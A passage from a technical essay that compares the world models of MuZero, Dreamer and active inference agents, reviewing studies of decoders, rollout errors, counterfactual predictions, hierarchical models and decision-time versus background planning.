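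The proof assumes, among other things, that the costs over time reveal every part of the state, and this assumption nearly answers the philosophical question by itself. In the example of the spring, a cost on position alone is enough, because speed changes the next position and therefore the next cost. If the weight also had a light whose brightness varied but never affected the cost, the assumption would fail, and the latent state would not need to include the light.

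The theorem is consistent with the example of the coloured rooms. A model that predicts only costs recovers a hidden cause if that cause eventually affects the costs, but there is no guarantee that it recovers the others. The theorem also assumes a very favourable setting, with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, and no comparable result exists for a neural network that learns Atari. Even in this setting, because the algorithm ignores the content of the measurements, it learns from a single number per step, and its error bounds grow faster with the size of the system than those of standard methods.

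The algorithm also doesn't quite learn a generative model. The Kalman estimate is a belief about hidden causes, but the algorithm doesn't learn the likelihood, which is the matrix that turns states into measurements. In this setting, though, the latent state contains enough information for an engineer to find that matrix with an ordinary linear regression.

### What a decoder finds in MuZero's latent states

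In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with MuZero itself. They trained agents on two board games and three Atari games, adding a decoder that turns latent states back into board positions or screens. For each game, they also trained an agent without the decoder, to see whether the decoder affected play. The board-game scores are Elo ratings, with the agent without a decoder fixed at 1,000, and the Atari scores are average returns.

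| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Decoded view of the current situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | 1,089 | 1,000 | Stones accurate |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Mostly accurate, some blurred pieces |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Outlines match, ball missing |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Moving figures blurred |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball visible but blurred |

These views come from situations like those late in training. For situations from early in training, which the final agent rarely meets, the decoder drew misplaced stones and left out whole objects. The pictures also got worse as the model predicted further ahead.

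The contrast between the games fits the theory. In Go, almost every stone can affect who wins, so a model trained to predict the winner should learn to represent them all. Much of an Atari screen doesn't affect the score. But Go boards are also visually simpler than Atari screens, which is how Guei and colleagues explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A bigger difficulty in using these results to defend MuZero is that the decoder was trained together with the rest of the agent, so its errors shaped the latent states. In the Atari games, Guei and colleagues gave the decoder's loss a weight of 25 and added a further loss that ties predicted latent states to encoded ones, so these are not the latent states of the original MuZero. A cleaner test would freeze a trained MuZero and then fit a decoder to it, so that the decoder could use only information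 already in the latent states.

In a further set of runs on Breakout, the decoded screens were mostly wrong when the decoder's weight was 15 or below, and much better when it was 25 or above. The agents' scores showed no such trend. Among the agents with the additional loss, the average return was 384 at a weight of 1 and 359 at a weight of 25. So an agent can play Breakout well whether or not anyone can recover the screen from its latent states.

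The information may have been present even at the low weights, because a low weight also slows the decoder's learning, so the decoder may have failed to read it. An agent that returns the ball hundreds of times must have some record of where it is, yet even the better decoder left the ball out. The ball covers only a few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. A bad picture is therefore weak evidence that the latent state lacks something, and it is also hard to infer from a jointly trained decoder's good picture that the original MuZero has it.

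The theorem and the experiment suggest that MuZero's latent states often contain much of the world's structure, especially where most of that structure matters for winning. But the latent states aren't a substitute for a likelihood, because how much they contain depends on the reward. If each room in a game had walls of a different colour, and the colours didn't affect the score, MuZero's loss wouldn't require the model to predict the right colour.

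### Active inference without a decoder

The remaining reply rejects the definition. If active inference researchers build agents without a decoder, it would be odd to count the lack of one against MuZero.

The standard deep active inference design predicts observations. In *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020) built an agent for a task in which a car must first roll backwards to gain enough speed to climb a steep hill. The agent observes only a noisy reading of its position, not its speed. Three small networks learn the transition probabilities, the approximate posterior and the likelihood p(o | s) by minimising free energy.

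To choose an action, the agent looks 90 steps ahead, in three blocks of 30. It can throttle left or right in each block, so there are eight plans, and it samples 100 futures for each. It scores a plan by adding up, over the 90 steps, how far the predicted states are from a preferred state near the top of the hill and how uncertain the decoder's predicted observations are.

When the car may start at any speed, driving right immediately sometimes reaches the top quickly, but the outcome depends on the unknown speed. Going left first is more reliable, and the agent does this if the uncertainty term has enough weight. In this design the preferences apply to hidden states, so only the uncertainty term needs the decoder. Without the decoder, the agent could still pursue its goal, but it could no longer favor the plan with the more predictable outcome.

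Other active inference researchers have dropped the decoder, and Taniguchi and colleagues mention contrastive methods among the newer approaches. *Contrastive Active Inference* (2021) is one example. A contrastive method trains a network to pick out which of several observations belongs to a given latent state, so the network doesn't have to generate an image.

This changes less than it appears to. A network that does the task perfectly gives each pair of state and observation a score proportional to

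p(o | s) / p(o)

which is the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the observation. By Bayes' rule, multiplying this ratio by the prior p(s) gives the posterior. In the dark corridor, where the lamp sensor fires with probability 0.9 in C and 0.1 in A and B, the ratio for a firing sensor is 0.9/0.367, or 2.45, in C and 0.27 in each of the others. Multiplying 2.45 by the prior of one third gives 0.82, the same belief that the agent reached with the full likelihood.

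The ratio is also useful for curiosity. The average of its logarithm is the amount the agent can expect to learn from a reading. In the corridor this is 0.33 nats, out of the 1.10 that would remove all doubt about the cell. An agent can estimate this average from stored observations. With the ratio alone, though, it can only judge how well a given observation fits a given state, and can't produce an observation it hasn't stored.

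Taniguchi and colleagues describe the boundary between generative and discriminative approaches as somewhat blurred, since one can interpret contrastive learning as generative. Decoder-free active inference therefore shows that a generative model needn't be able to produce images. But this gives little support for calling MuZero's model generative, because a contrastive agent still learns how observations depend on hidden states, and MuZero's loss has no term for that.

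### Agents between MuZero and Dreamer

Several agents fall between MuZero and Dreamer and help show where we could draw a line between generative models and others. A simple test is whether anything in a model's training would correct it if it confused the red room with the blue one.

EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn Atari games from limited data, adds a *consistency loss*. During training, the dynamics function predicts a future latent state, the representation function encodes the real observation from that moment, and the loss penalizes the difference between the two. So real future observations shape the model's predictions, which they don't in MuZero. But the target is the encoded observation, so if the representation function gives red and blue the same code, the loss doesn't penalize confusing them. EfficientZero uses a method from image recognition that keeps the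 representation function from giving everything the same code, but this doesn't force it to keep any particular detail.

A consistency loss doesn't let a model represent random outcomes either, since a deterministic dynamics function still predicts a single latent state. If a move led at random to the red or the blue room, Stochastic MuZero could represent both outcomes, as long as its encoder distinguished the two rooms.

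Some agents remove the decoder from Dreamer. They can keep Dreamer's prior and encoder, but they need something to replace the reconstruction error, or the codes could end up carrying no information. Dreaming uses contrastive learning and, according to Taniguchi and colleagues, did better than Dreamer on tasks where the observations were hard to reconstruct. Whether MuDreamer and Dreamer-CDP are generative depends on what they predict in place of the observation.

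| What training compares with reality at the next step | Example | Would training correct a confusion of red and blue? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, value and policy | MuZero | No |
| The encoded observation | EfficientZero | Only if the encoder keeps them apart |
| A probability for each possible code | Stochastic MuZero | Only if the encoder keeps them apart |
| Which of several observations is the real one | Dreaming | Yes, if both colours are among the choices |
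| The observation itself | Dreamer | Yes |

By Friston's definition, the last two rows have a likelihood, either in full or up to a factor that doesn't depend on the hidden state, while the first row has none. The two in the middle predict something derived from observations, so one could call them generative models of their own codes. How much information those codes carry about the agent's sensations depends on the encoder, so only experiments on particular models can settle how far these agents meet the observation condition. The original MuZero doesn't meet it, even though its latent states may happen to contain much of the information in an observation.

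The agents that Guei and colleagues trained give some reason to doubt the observation condition. With a decoder added, MuZero can predict what it would observe after an imagined move, so it meets the condition. But its search never uses the decoded image, and it plays about as well as it did without the decoder. Dreamer doesn't use its decoder during imagination either. A defender of the condition can reply that observations still matter because they give the latent states content that doesn't depend on the reward. Dreamer's decoder does this, and so, to some extent, does the one that Guei and colleagues added. In the agent that drove the car, predicted observations also helped to choose the plan, since the agent compared how uncertain its position readings would be.

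## How far ahead, and over which alternatives, do the models predict?

MuZero and Dreamer can both run their models forward for any number of steps and get a prediction for every action, including actions the agent has never tried. This meets the future and alternatives conditions if they are read literally, but a model that returned random numbers for each action would meet them too. So it matters how accurate the predictions are, both several steps ahead and for actions the agent wouldn't normally take.

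### Rollouts and values

In training, MuZero unrolls its model for 5 steps, but its search goes deeper. In the agents that Guei and colleagues trained, the search tree reached an average depth of 15 moves with 400 simulations in 9×9 Go and Gomoku, and with 50 simulations in Pong. Dreamer imagines 15 steps at a time. Both agents use a learned value function to estimate the return from later steps.

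The value covers far more of the future than the rollout does. If an agent earns the same reward at every step and its discount factor is 0.997, as in Dreamer, the first 15 steps account for only 4.4% of the return, and the rest comes from the critic's estimate. But the value doesn't describe the events that lead to the reward. A Dreamer agent 20 minutes away from a diamond may give its present state a higher value because of the diamond, yet no rollout from that state contains one. Temporal depth in Friston's sense concerns predicted consequences, so the length of the rollout is a better guide to it than the discount factor.

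### Value errors in MuZero's model

In a study first published in 2023, Jinke He and colleagues tested in detail how well MuZero's model predicts. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without random effects, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They chose these environments because nothing in them is random or hidden, the setting that suits MuZero best.

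To measure the model's error, they took a state and a sequence of actions and compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total the actions earned. In the corridor, going down three times from A earns a discounted reward of 0.81. A model that predicted rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.8 for the three moves would give 0.09 + 0.648, or about 0.74, so its error would be about 0.07. The measure leaves out MuZero's value network, so it tests only the model.

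When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily up to the longest sequences tested. Those were as long as the sequences over which the model was unrolled in training, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

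He and colleagues next tested how well the model predicts the results of actions the agent would rarely take. For each sampled state, they went through all 256 possible action sequences, which were eight actions long in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data covered fewer alternatives.

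The most interesting alternatives are policies better than the agent's current one. To test these, He and colleagues saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. The models were most accurate about policies from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents later learned. This pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because rewards differ little between policies over only five steps. If a model doesn't predict a higher return for a better policy, searching longer with it won't help the agent find that policy.

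Finally, they tested whether the model could support a search on its own. They removed the policy prior, so the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the prior, searching with the learned model improved modestly on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

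The prior also kept the search where the model was accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 steps of training, a search with the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions than a search without it, and the model made smaller errors along the way. The prior only saves time in AlphaZero, which has a perfect simulator, but in MuZero it also keeps the search away from predictions that are likely to be wrong.

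This was a hard test of unaided search because the search looked up to 16, 128 and 32 steps ahead in the three environments, well beyond the lengths for which training had unrolled the model. An ordinary MuZero search would rely on the value network long before that. With the value network in place, the agents in the same study did substantially better by searching than by following the prior alone, though the value network may account for part of the improvement. The results therefore show that the model's predictions become unreliable within tens of steps and for unfamiliar courses of action, but not that MuZero's search is useless. He and colleagues add that their findings may not carry over to agents with extra losses, such as EfficientZero.

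### Leaving the region of real observations

MuZero's loss allows the latent states in a rollout to differ from those the agent would compute from real observations, and de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found in *Visualizing MuZero Models* that they do. Their agents learned Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task like the one Çatal and colleagues used. The latent states had as few as four numbers, so they could be plotted.

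They computed the latent states for one successful episode in two ways. First they encoded every real observation. Then they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to predict the later states from the same actions. The predicted states occupied a completely different region of the latent space from the encoded ones, even though both represented the same drive up the same hill. This happened repeatedly across runs.

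A rollout in the wrong region can still predict the future correctly, since the prediction function can learn to make accurate predictions from both regions. To test this, de Vries and colleagues let agents see the real state of the car only once every so many steps, so that they had to rely on their predicted latent states in between. All the agents kept solving the task when they saw the car once every ten steps. With longer gaps most began to fail, but one agent, trained with a consistency loss as EfficientZero is, still succeeded with 200 steps between observations. These results come from a single run of each agent and concern one familiar route to one goal, so they are evidence of how far ahead the models can predict, but provide little evidence about how well they predict alternatives.

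Guei and colleagues followed up both studies in more complicated games. In Go and Gomoku, the model could predict from the first position to the end of a game, and the decoded boards still followed the real game fairly closely. In the three Atari games, rollouts stayed that close for only about five steps, the length used in training.

They also varied how many simulations the trained agents used to search. In Go and Gomoku, the agents played better with more simulations. In Pong, they already had the best possible score and kept it. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, their scores fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands, perhaps because the search went so deep that it relied on inaccurate predictions.

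Guei et al. explain that search can succeed despite a flawed model because MuZero estimates an action's value by averaging many predictions, whose errors can cancel. If the true value is 0.5, for example, predictions of 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 average to the right answer. In Go, averaging over 15 or more predicted steps reduced the error considerably. In Pong it did not, but the errors stayed within a limited range. The explanation works only if the errors cancel or are about the same for every action. If the model consistently overrated unfamiliar moves, averaging more predictions would not correct the search. He et al. measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so their results don't settle whether MuZero's model has this fault.

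### What fades in Dreamer's kind of rollout

Dreamer predicts *prior* states without an observation and infers *posterior* states with one. If its imagination worked perfectly, the prior states would keep everything that still mattered in the posterior states.

In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured how much information imagined states keep about obstacles. They trained a recurrent state-space model, the same design as Dreamer's world model, on 96,000 frames of expert driving in a simulator. Dreamer trains an actor in imagination, but their active inference agent planned at each moment by minimising a version of expected free energy. They then trained a small network to detect obstacles on the road from posterior states, and applied the same network to imagined states.

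The detector's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Latent state | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|
| Posterior, with the observation | 0.85 |
| 1 imagined step later | 0.79 |
| 5 steps | 0.77 |
| 10 steps | 0.74 |
| 15 steps | 0.71 |

The largest loss came at the first step without an observation. The planner avoided all 28 obstacles when Kwon and colleagues gave it their coordinates, but none when it had to plan without them. The planner also estimated its uncertainty by comparing five networks that each predicted the next state. Their disagreement was no better than chance at telling scenes with obstacles from clear ones (an AUC of 0.52), because all five networks lost the obstacle in the same way. An agent that seeks information where its model is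 uncertain would therefore have had no reason to look again.

The study covers one trained model, and the detector learned only from posterior states, so the detector may have misread imagined ones. Kwon and colleagues reasonably reply that a fixed mismatch would cause one drop at the first step and no further decline, but a mismatch that grew with every imagined step would produce the same figures. The study leaves open whether DreamerV3 has the same gap. DreamerV3 also learns from its own behavior, and its reward predictor encourages the latent state to keep track of anything that lowers reward.

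In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested whether DreamerV3's imagined rollouts change with floor friction. They used a publicly released agent that makes a simulated two-legged figure walk, and varied the friction over 13 settings. On slippery floors, the agent's reward fell from about 650 to about 200. They measured how far the body's position departed from where it would be if it kept its current velocity, since footfalls and slips show up as departures. Over 64 steps, these departures varied with friction in the simulator but stayed flat in the model's rollouts.

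They conclude that the model continues familiar movements without representing the forces behind them. However, they acknowledge that each rollout started from only five observations, less than one full stride, which may not have been enough to reveal that the floor was slippery. If that explains the result, the result is stronger evidence about what the model can infer from so few observations than about how well it models friction.

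In the same paper, Schäfer and colleagues retrained the agent with rollouts of 64 steps instead of 15. Its training was unstable, and its reward reached about 400 rather than 955. They don't claim that prediction errors caused this, but the result suggests that one can't make Dreamer imagine further ahead just by changing a setting without harming its training.

Errors in imagined rollouts can also be hard to notice. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent state-space models with models that predict a simulated robot's joint positions and speeds directly. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, the direct model soon produced unstable predictions with high uncertainty. The recurrent model's rollout drifted towards states that were common in training, and its uncertainty fell even as its predictions moved further from what the simulator would have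 done. For example, a rollout that began with a stumble could turn into ordinary walking. When the familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. Berger and colleagues call the drift an observation rather than a definitive finding, because they identified it from plots of the rollouts.

Several other measurements also show errors growing, but by very different amounts. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark of simple grid worlds whose rules can change, a DreamerV3-style model's rollout error rose about fourfold over 16 steps. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared real and imagined driving under identical actions and found that predictions were reliable over short horizons, after which errors accumulated. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives a more favourable result for another latent world model, whose error after 15 model steps (75 environment steps) was still only 19% of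 the error from assuming that nothing moved. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) reports that a drone with a DreamerV3-style model could fly on its imagined state without sensor input, although longer flights would require it to use its sensors periodically.

These results mostly concern actions that the agent or an expert actually took. For such actions, predictions over about 15 steps are imperfect but good enough to use for learning or flying. That satisfies the future condition, since none of the papers on active inference requires exact predictions. The results also put Dreamer's useful depth at tens of steps, far short of Friston's examples of mornings and Christmases.

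### A tree and a single path

With 4 actions and 15 steps, there are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible action sequences. MuZero and Dreamer each examine only a tiny fraction of them, and they sample that fraction differently.

| | MuZero (Atari) | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rollouts start | The agent's present situation | Up to 1,024 stored situations per batch |
| Predicted steps | Up to 50 per choice | Up to 15,360 per batch |
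| Several actions from the same latent state | Yes | No, one sampled sequence |
| Several outcomes of the same action | No | Yes, by sampling |

MuZero's search branches, but with four actions to choose from, 50 simulations are too few to cover every sequence of up to three moves, which would take 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predicted steps. The Pong trees that reached a depth of 15 with 50 simulations must therefore have been narrow, with at least 15 of the 50 predicted steps on a single path.

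Dreamer follows one path from each starting state. Even if every rollout began in the same state and none repeated another, it would take about a million batches of 1,024 rollouts to cover the 1.07 billion sequences. In practice, the actor mostly samples actions to which it already gives high probability. Suppose it gives one action a probability of 0.91 and each of the other three 0.03. In each batch, about 31 rollouts will begin with any particular unlikely action, and about one will begin with any particular sequence of two unlikely actions. A particular sequence of three will begin a rollout about once in 36 batches. Dreamer therefore often imagines small departures from the actor's usual behaviour, but seldom a long detour such as rolling backwards for 30 steps before climbing a hill. It imagines more detours when the actor is more random.

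*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) treats Dreamer's single path as a limitation. It changes training so that the model explores many latent states in parallel and can keep track of competing possibilities. In a simple game of chase, this raised the score by 4.5% and made it less variable.

Dreamer's rollouts over the course of training, even taken together, don't seem to count as its representation of the alternatives, because Dreamer doesn't keep them. Each one only slightly changes the actor's probabilities and the critic's estimates. If someone kept the trained actor and deleted the world model, the agent would act just as skilfully in the short term as long as its latent state still updated, but it could no longer predict where another action leads. The actor may assign the action "up" a probability of 0.03 in some state because of thousands of imagined failures, but that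 number doesn't describe any of them.

The world model itself is a better candidate. Given any latent state and action, its sequence model and dynamics predictor return a distribution over what comes next. The world model can therefore cover an alternative that no rollout has followed, just as the dark corridor's tables cover all eight sequences of moves even when nobody works them out. The alternatives condition cannot require an agent to examine every course of action, since the active inference agent that drove the car up the hill compared only eight plans. Dreamer does not compare alternatives when it chooses an action, but that bears on the selection condition.

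### Predictions for untried actions

This defence assumes that the model's predictions about untried actions are meaningful. Suppose the agent in the corridor has always gone down from B. If its model is a lookup table, the entry for going up from B is blank, but a neural network still outputs a prediction. It might correctly predict that going up leads to A, because going up has the same effect elsewhere. Or it might predict C, because C has always followed B.

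In the second case, the model ignores the action. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) lists this as one of three ways a world model can go wrong, and observes that such a model behaves more like a video generator than a controllable world model. *AD-WM* (2026) explains why ordinary training permits it. Training checks the prediction only for the action the agent took, while planning compares the outcomes of different actions in the same state. A model can therefore have a low average error and still barely distinguish between actions. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026), a paper on robotics, argues that the usual measures miss this and calls for tests based on counterfactual actions.

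MuZero's and Dreamer's models distinguish between actions, at least for behavior close to what the agent usually does. If Dreamer's model ignored actions, every action would appear to bring the same return, and the actor could learn nothing from imagined trajectories. Search with MuZero's learned model improved on the policy prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, which it could not have done if the model ignored actions.

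The evidence is less encouraging for actions further from those habits. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the actions in rollouts of DreamerV3 and three other world models with random ones. If a model's uncertainty reflected how unfamiliar the situation was, its predictions should have become more spread out. In DreamerV3 the spread (the entropy of the predicted distribution) rose by only 2% to 14% on four tasks. In another test, with 48 rollouts of 40 random actions each, the predicted states went far outside the range of the agent's experience, but the model's confidence stayed the same.

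This result can be reconciled with *Biased Dreams*, in which rollouts returned to familiar states. The rollouts that Berger and colleagues plotted followed the trained policy, which tends to lead back to such states, whereas Wen and colleagues used random actions. In both studies, the model's uncertainty estimates did not reveal the error.

Wen and colleagues then changed how the model learns its predictions. By their analysis, mixing a fixed 1% of a uniform distribution into Dreamer's predictions amounts to treating every transition as having the same amount of evidence, even those the agent has never experienced. In their version, the uniform share is small for familiar combinations of state and action and larger for unfamiliar ones, and imagined rewards count for less when the steps leading to them had little support. With this change, the DreamerV3 model's uncertainty was 30% to 133%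 higher under random actions than under the true ones. In a single controlled comparison, an agent that turned back when the uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in a maze with one altered dead end in 190 steps instead of 362.

Besides its use for safety, this kind of uncertainty matters for active inference because an agent can deliberately reduce its uncertainty only if its model shows where it lacks evidence. A standard Dreamer can represent several possible outcomes of an action, but it can't reliably distinguish an action with a random outcome from one the agent has never tried.

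A model can have counterfactual depth even if it is accurate only for actions close to those its policy usually takes. A mistaken prediction is still a prediction. A person who has never skied can represent the consequences of a steep run, though perhaps badly. If mistakes ruled out depth, the active inference driver that forgot its obstacles would lack it too. A model that predicts the same future whatever the action is different, because nothing in it corresponds to a difference between courses of action.

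Between these cases, the reasonable test is whether the predicted differences between actions match the real ones, and for how many unusual steps in a row they keep matching. By this test, MuZero and Dreamer have counterfactual depth within some range of their current behaviour. Results from He et al. suggest that in Lunar Lander and Breakout, MuZero's range is too small for a search to find a good policy from scratch. In Go it is probably much larger, since longer searches keep improving play. Nobody has published a comparable ranking of action sequences for Dreamer, so the size of its range is less certain.

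Training can widen the range of actions whose results a model predicts accurately. When an online agent such as DreamerV3 learns in imagination that an untried action earns a high reward, it will try the action, and the result will correct the model if the prediction was wrong. Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings and cannot correct its model this way, which helps to explain why its training penalises departures from the recorded behaviour.

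### Long horizons and separate timescales

A model can predict far into the future through a long rollout or by having a level that takes larger steps. Zidan and colleagues note that hierarchical world models reduce compounding error because their upper levels cover long horizons in fewer predictions. If each prediction preserved 99% of the relevant information, 47% would remain after 75 steps of one action each. If an upper level could cover the same period in five steps of the same quality, 95% would remain. The upper level's steps are usually harder to predict, so the real gain will be smaller.

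Several agents are hierarchical, either in how they behave or in their world model. Director's behavior is hierarchical in that, as *Orbis 2* (2026) describes it, a high-level planner picks subgoals in latent space and a low-level policy carries them out. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) mentions two designs with hierarchical world models, THICK and HIEROS. HIEROS imagines trajectories at several timescales.

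*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a low-level model that predicts the next latent state and a high-level model that predicts across longer segments. The high-level model takes *macro-actions* as input, which are learned summaries of sequences of ordinary actions. The upper level therefore searches over fewer steps and fewer alternatives.

In that system both levels use the same kind of latent state. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and Rabbat, 2026) gives each level its own kind, so that upper levels can drop fast, unpredictable detail and keep what changes slowly. When a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze from images, planning with one level succeeded 18% of the time. Planning with three levels succeeded 73% of the time and took less computation. Both the longer steps and the more abstract goals contributed to the gain.

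Standard MuZero has one dynamics function, and each of its steps covers one action. Its search can look 15 or 30 moves ahead, but this doesn't add a second level to the model. Variants such as *OptionZero* (2025) plan over *options*, which are learned sequences of actions that the search can treat as one choice. Options lengthen the step, but a longer step alone doesn't give the model a separate set of slowly changing causes.

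Standard Dreamer also has one level. Its recurrent state can hold information that changes slowly, such as which of several corridors the agent is in, but the same network updates the whole state after every action. The design doesn't reserve part of the state for slow causes or make them supply the context for faster ones. Dreamer 4 also predicts frame by frame at a single rate.

This kind of model can be given more levels under the same theory. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) describes a navigating robot whose world model extends Dreamer's recurrent state-space design with an upper and a lower level. Each level has its own recurrent and random parts, and its own KL term in the loss. The upper state depends only on its own past, while the lower state also depends on the upper one and on the robot's actions. Both levels update at every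 step, but a time constant makes the upper one change more slowly. This separates the timescales less sharply than *Deep temporal models and active inference* does, where the upper level changes state fewer times than the lower.

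## Do imagined rollouts count if they are used only in training?

Dreamer's world model can predict where many courses of action would lead, but a trained Dreamer doesn't make these predictions while it acts. MuZero makes them before every move. The selection condition depends on this difference in timing, which reinforcement learning researchers describe as a difference between two kinds of planning.

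Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define decision-time planning as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state. The agent runs its model forward from that state, estimates the return of the available actions, acts, and usually discards the estimates. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to keep improving a stored policy or value function for many states, so it only has to look up an answer when it acts. In the corridor, a decision-time planner in B might simulate "down, down" and "up, up", predict returns of 0.9 and 0, and go down. A background planner would already have run rollouts like these from all three inner cells and stored "down" for B.

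Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, observe that decision-time planners often adapt quickly to new situations but may fall short where rewards are rare or strategy matters, as in Go. Background planners often need less real experience than model-free agents but, like them, struggle in unfamiliar situations. MuZero plans both at decision time and in the background.

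### One kind of model, two uses

Before Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues built PlaNet (2019), which learned a recurrent state-space model and had no policy network. To choose each action, PlaNet sampled many action sequences, ran the model forward from its current latent state to predict the reward each would earn, and sampled again near the best ones. It then took the first action of the resulting plan and planned again. *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) includes a harder test, with PlaNet as the baseline in a kart-racing game. The agent observed the race once, then planned and carried out 20 actions before observing it again, so its choices depended entirely on its rollouts.

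Dreamer kept this kind of model and replaced the search with an actor. Spieler and Behnke (2026) point out in *Dream-MPC* that one pass through a network takes much less compute than a search, which can evaluate hundreds or thousands of alternatives at every step. They call what Dreamer learns a "purely reactive policy" and describe its training as a form of offline planning.

Friston and colleagues also use the word "reactive", for reflexes that involve no anticipation, but the engineers use it more loosely. After training, Dreamer's encoder and sequence model still supply the actor's input, as *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) explains. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes Dreamer's model as playing no part once training is over.

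### The case against the trained agent

The argument that a trained Dreamer fails the selection condition has three premises. First, the condition requires an agent to compare predicted futures when it chooses. Second, a trained Dreamer predicts no futures when it chooses. Third, the agent to which the condition applies is the trained, acting program.

Friston's remarks on sleep give some support to the first premise. He suggests that the thickness of a person's model rises and falls with the sleep–wake cycle, and that an unconscious person has only reflexes left, which reduce surprise in the present. A sleeping person has much the same brain as a waking one, so thickness in this sense depends on the inference going on at the time as well as on what the system is able to do.

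The second premise is true of the program as Hafner and colleagues wrote it, since nothing that runs during play generates imagined futures. It would be false only if the actor network had learned to look ahead within its own layers. That is somewhat plausible, because researchers have found something similar in another agent.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. DreamerV3 learns while it plays, so for most of the time it runs, the same program both acts and imagines. One could say that the agent is the whole learning system. A person's evening reflections are part of their mind even when the decisions they affect come the next day, and DreamerV3's rollouts likewise affect what it does later.

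This reply helps DreamerV3 only a little. Suppose it reaches a fork in a maze. Its training may be using imagined rollouts from other forks in its replay buffer, which will change how it behaves at later forks. But it chooses a turn at this fork by sampling from the actor's probabilities. The learning system as a whole does compare predicted returns, but it doesn't compare the futures available from its current position before it moves.

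The reply also applies only while the agent is learning. Dreamer 4 finishes its training before it plays its first game, so it never imagines rollouts while playing. A DreamerV3 agent would also stop imagining them if someone switched off its training. Its next action would come from the same probabilities whether or not training continued, which suggests that training was not part of how it chose that action.

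### Comparisons that the policy has stored

A second reply is that the policy contains the results of earlier comparisons, so the agent needn't repeat them. Alver and Precup's framework seems to support this. It treats any kind of planning as a procedure that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. Decision-time planning improves the policy at the current state, and background planning improves it at many states. If both run to completion on the same small, table-based model, they produce equally good behaviour. In the corridor, an observer couldn't tell the two planners apart by watching them move.

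The difference appears when we swap the rewards at the two ends, the same change that earlier distinguished a planner from an agent with only learned values. Suppose each agent is in C and has learned to go down. After the swap, someone corrects the reward predictions of every agent that has them and changes nothing else.

| Agent | Next move | What it takes to change its habit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-time planner | Up | Nothing further |
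| Dreamer, still training | Down | Enough imagined rollouts with the new rewards |
| Dreamer, training switched off | Down | Someone has to restart its training |
| Model-free learner | Down | Enough real episodes without a reward |

The stored policy records that "down" came out best, but not what it was compared with or why it was better, so correcting the reasons has no immediate effect. Calling the policy a record of comparisons also overstates what it contains, since Dreamer never scores one rollout directly against another.

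The second row shows that Dreamer still differs from a model-free learner, because it can reverse its habit through imagination alone, without entering either exit. Background planning therefore does use the model, though not in the way the selection condition describes.

### Active inference agents that do not plan

Some active inference agents also act without looking ahead, which might suggest that the selection condition is stricter than the theory behind it. *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference* (Paul, Isomura and Razi, 2024) compares two designs. One plans by computing the expected free energy of future steps with dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the planning period. The other uses *counterfactual learning* to learn a table that links states directly to actions.

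The agent keeps a "risk" value Γ. It sets Γ to 0.9 at the start of an episode and whenever an action leads to trouble, and lowers it as the goal gets nearer. Each state-action pair gets a weight of 1 − 2Γ in the update, so a Γ of 0.9 gives a weight of −0.8 and makes the agent less likely to repeat the action, while a Γ of 0.1 gives a weight of +0.8 and makes it more likely to.

Paul and colleagues first tested both designs on Cart Pole. After 100 episodes, they halved the range of positions and angles that counted as success. The learning agent did better than the planners before and after the change. The researchers had expected this because the task favors quick reactions and needs little foresight.

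They then used a maze with 900 states, where the shortest route takes 47 steps and an agent moving at random needs about 9,000. The planner learned its way within about ten episodes, while the learning agent needed many more. But the planner needs extra computation that the learning agent doesn't, and the amount grows in proportion to how far ahead the planner looks.

Paul and colleagues also combined the two designs. In each state, the mixed agent's probability for an action is proportional to

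P_learned^(1−β) × P_planned^β

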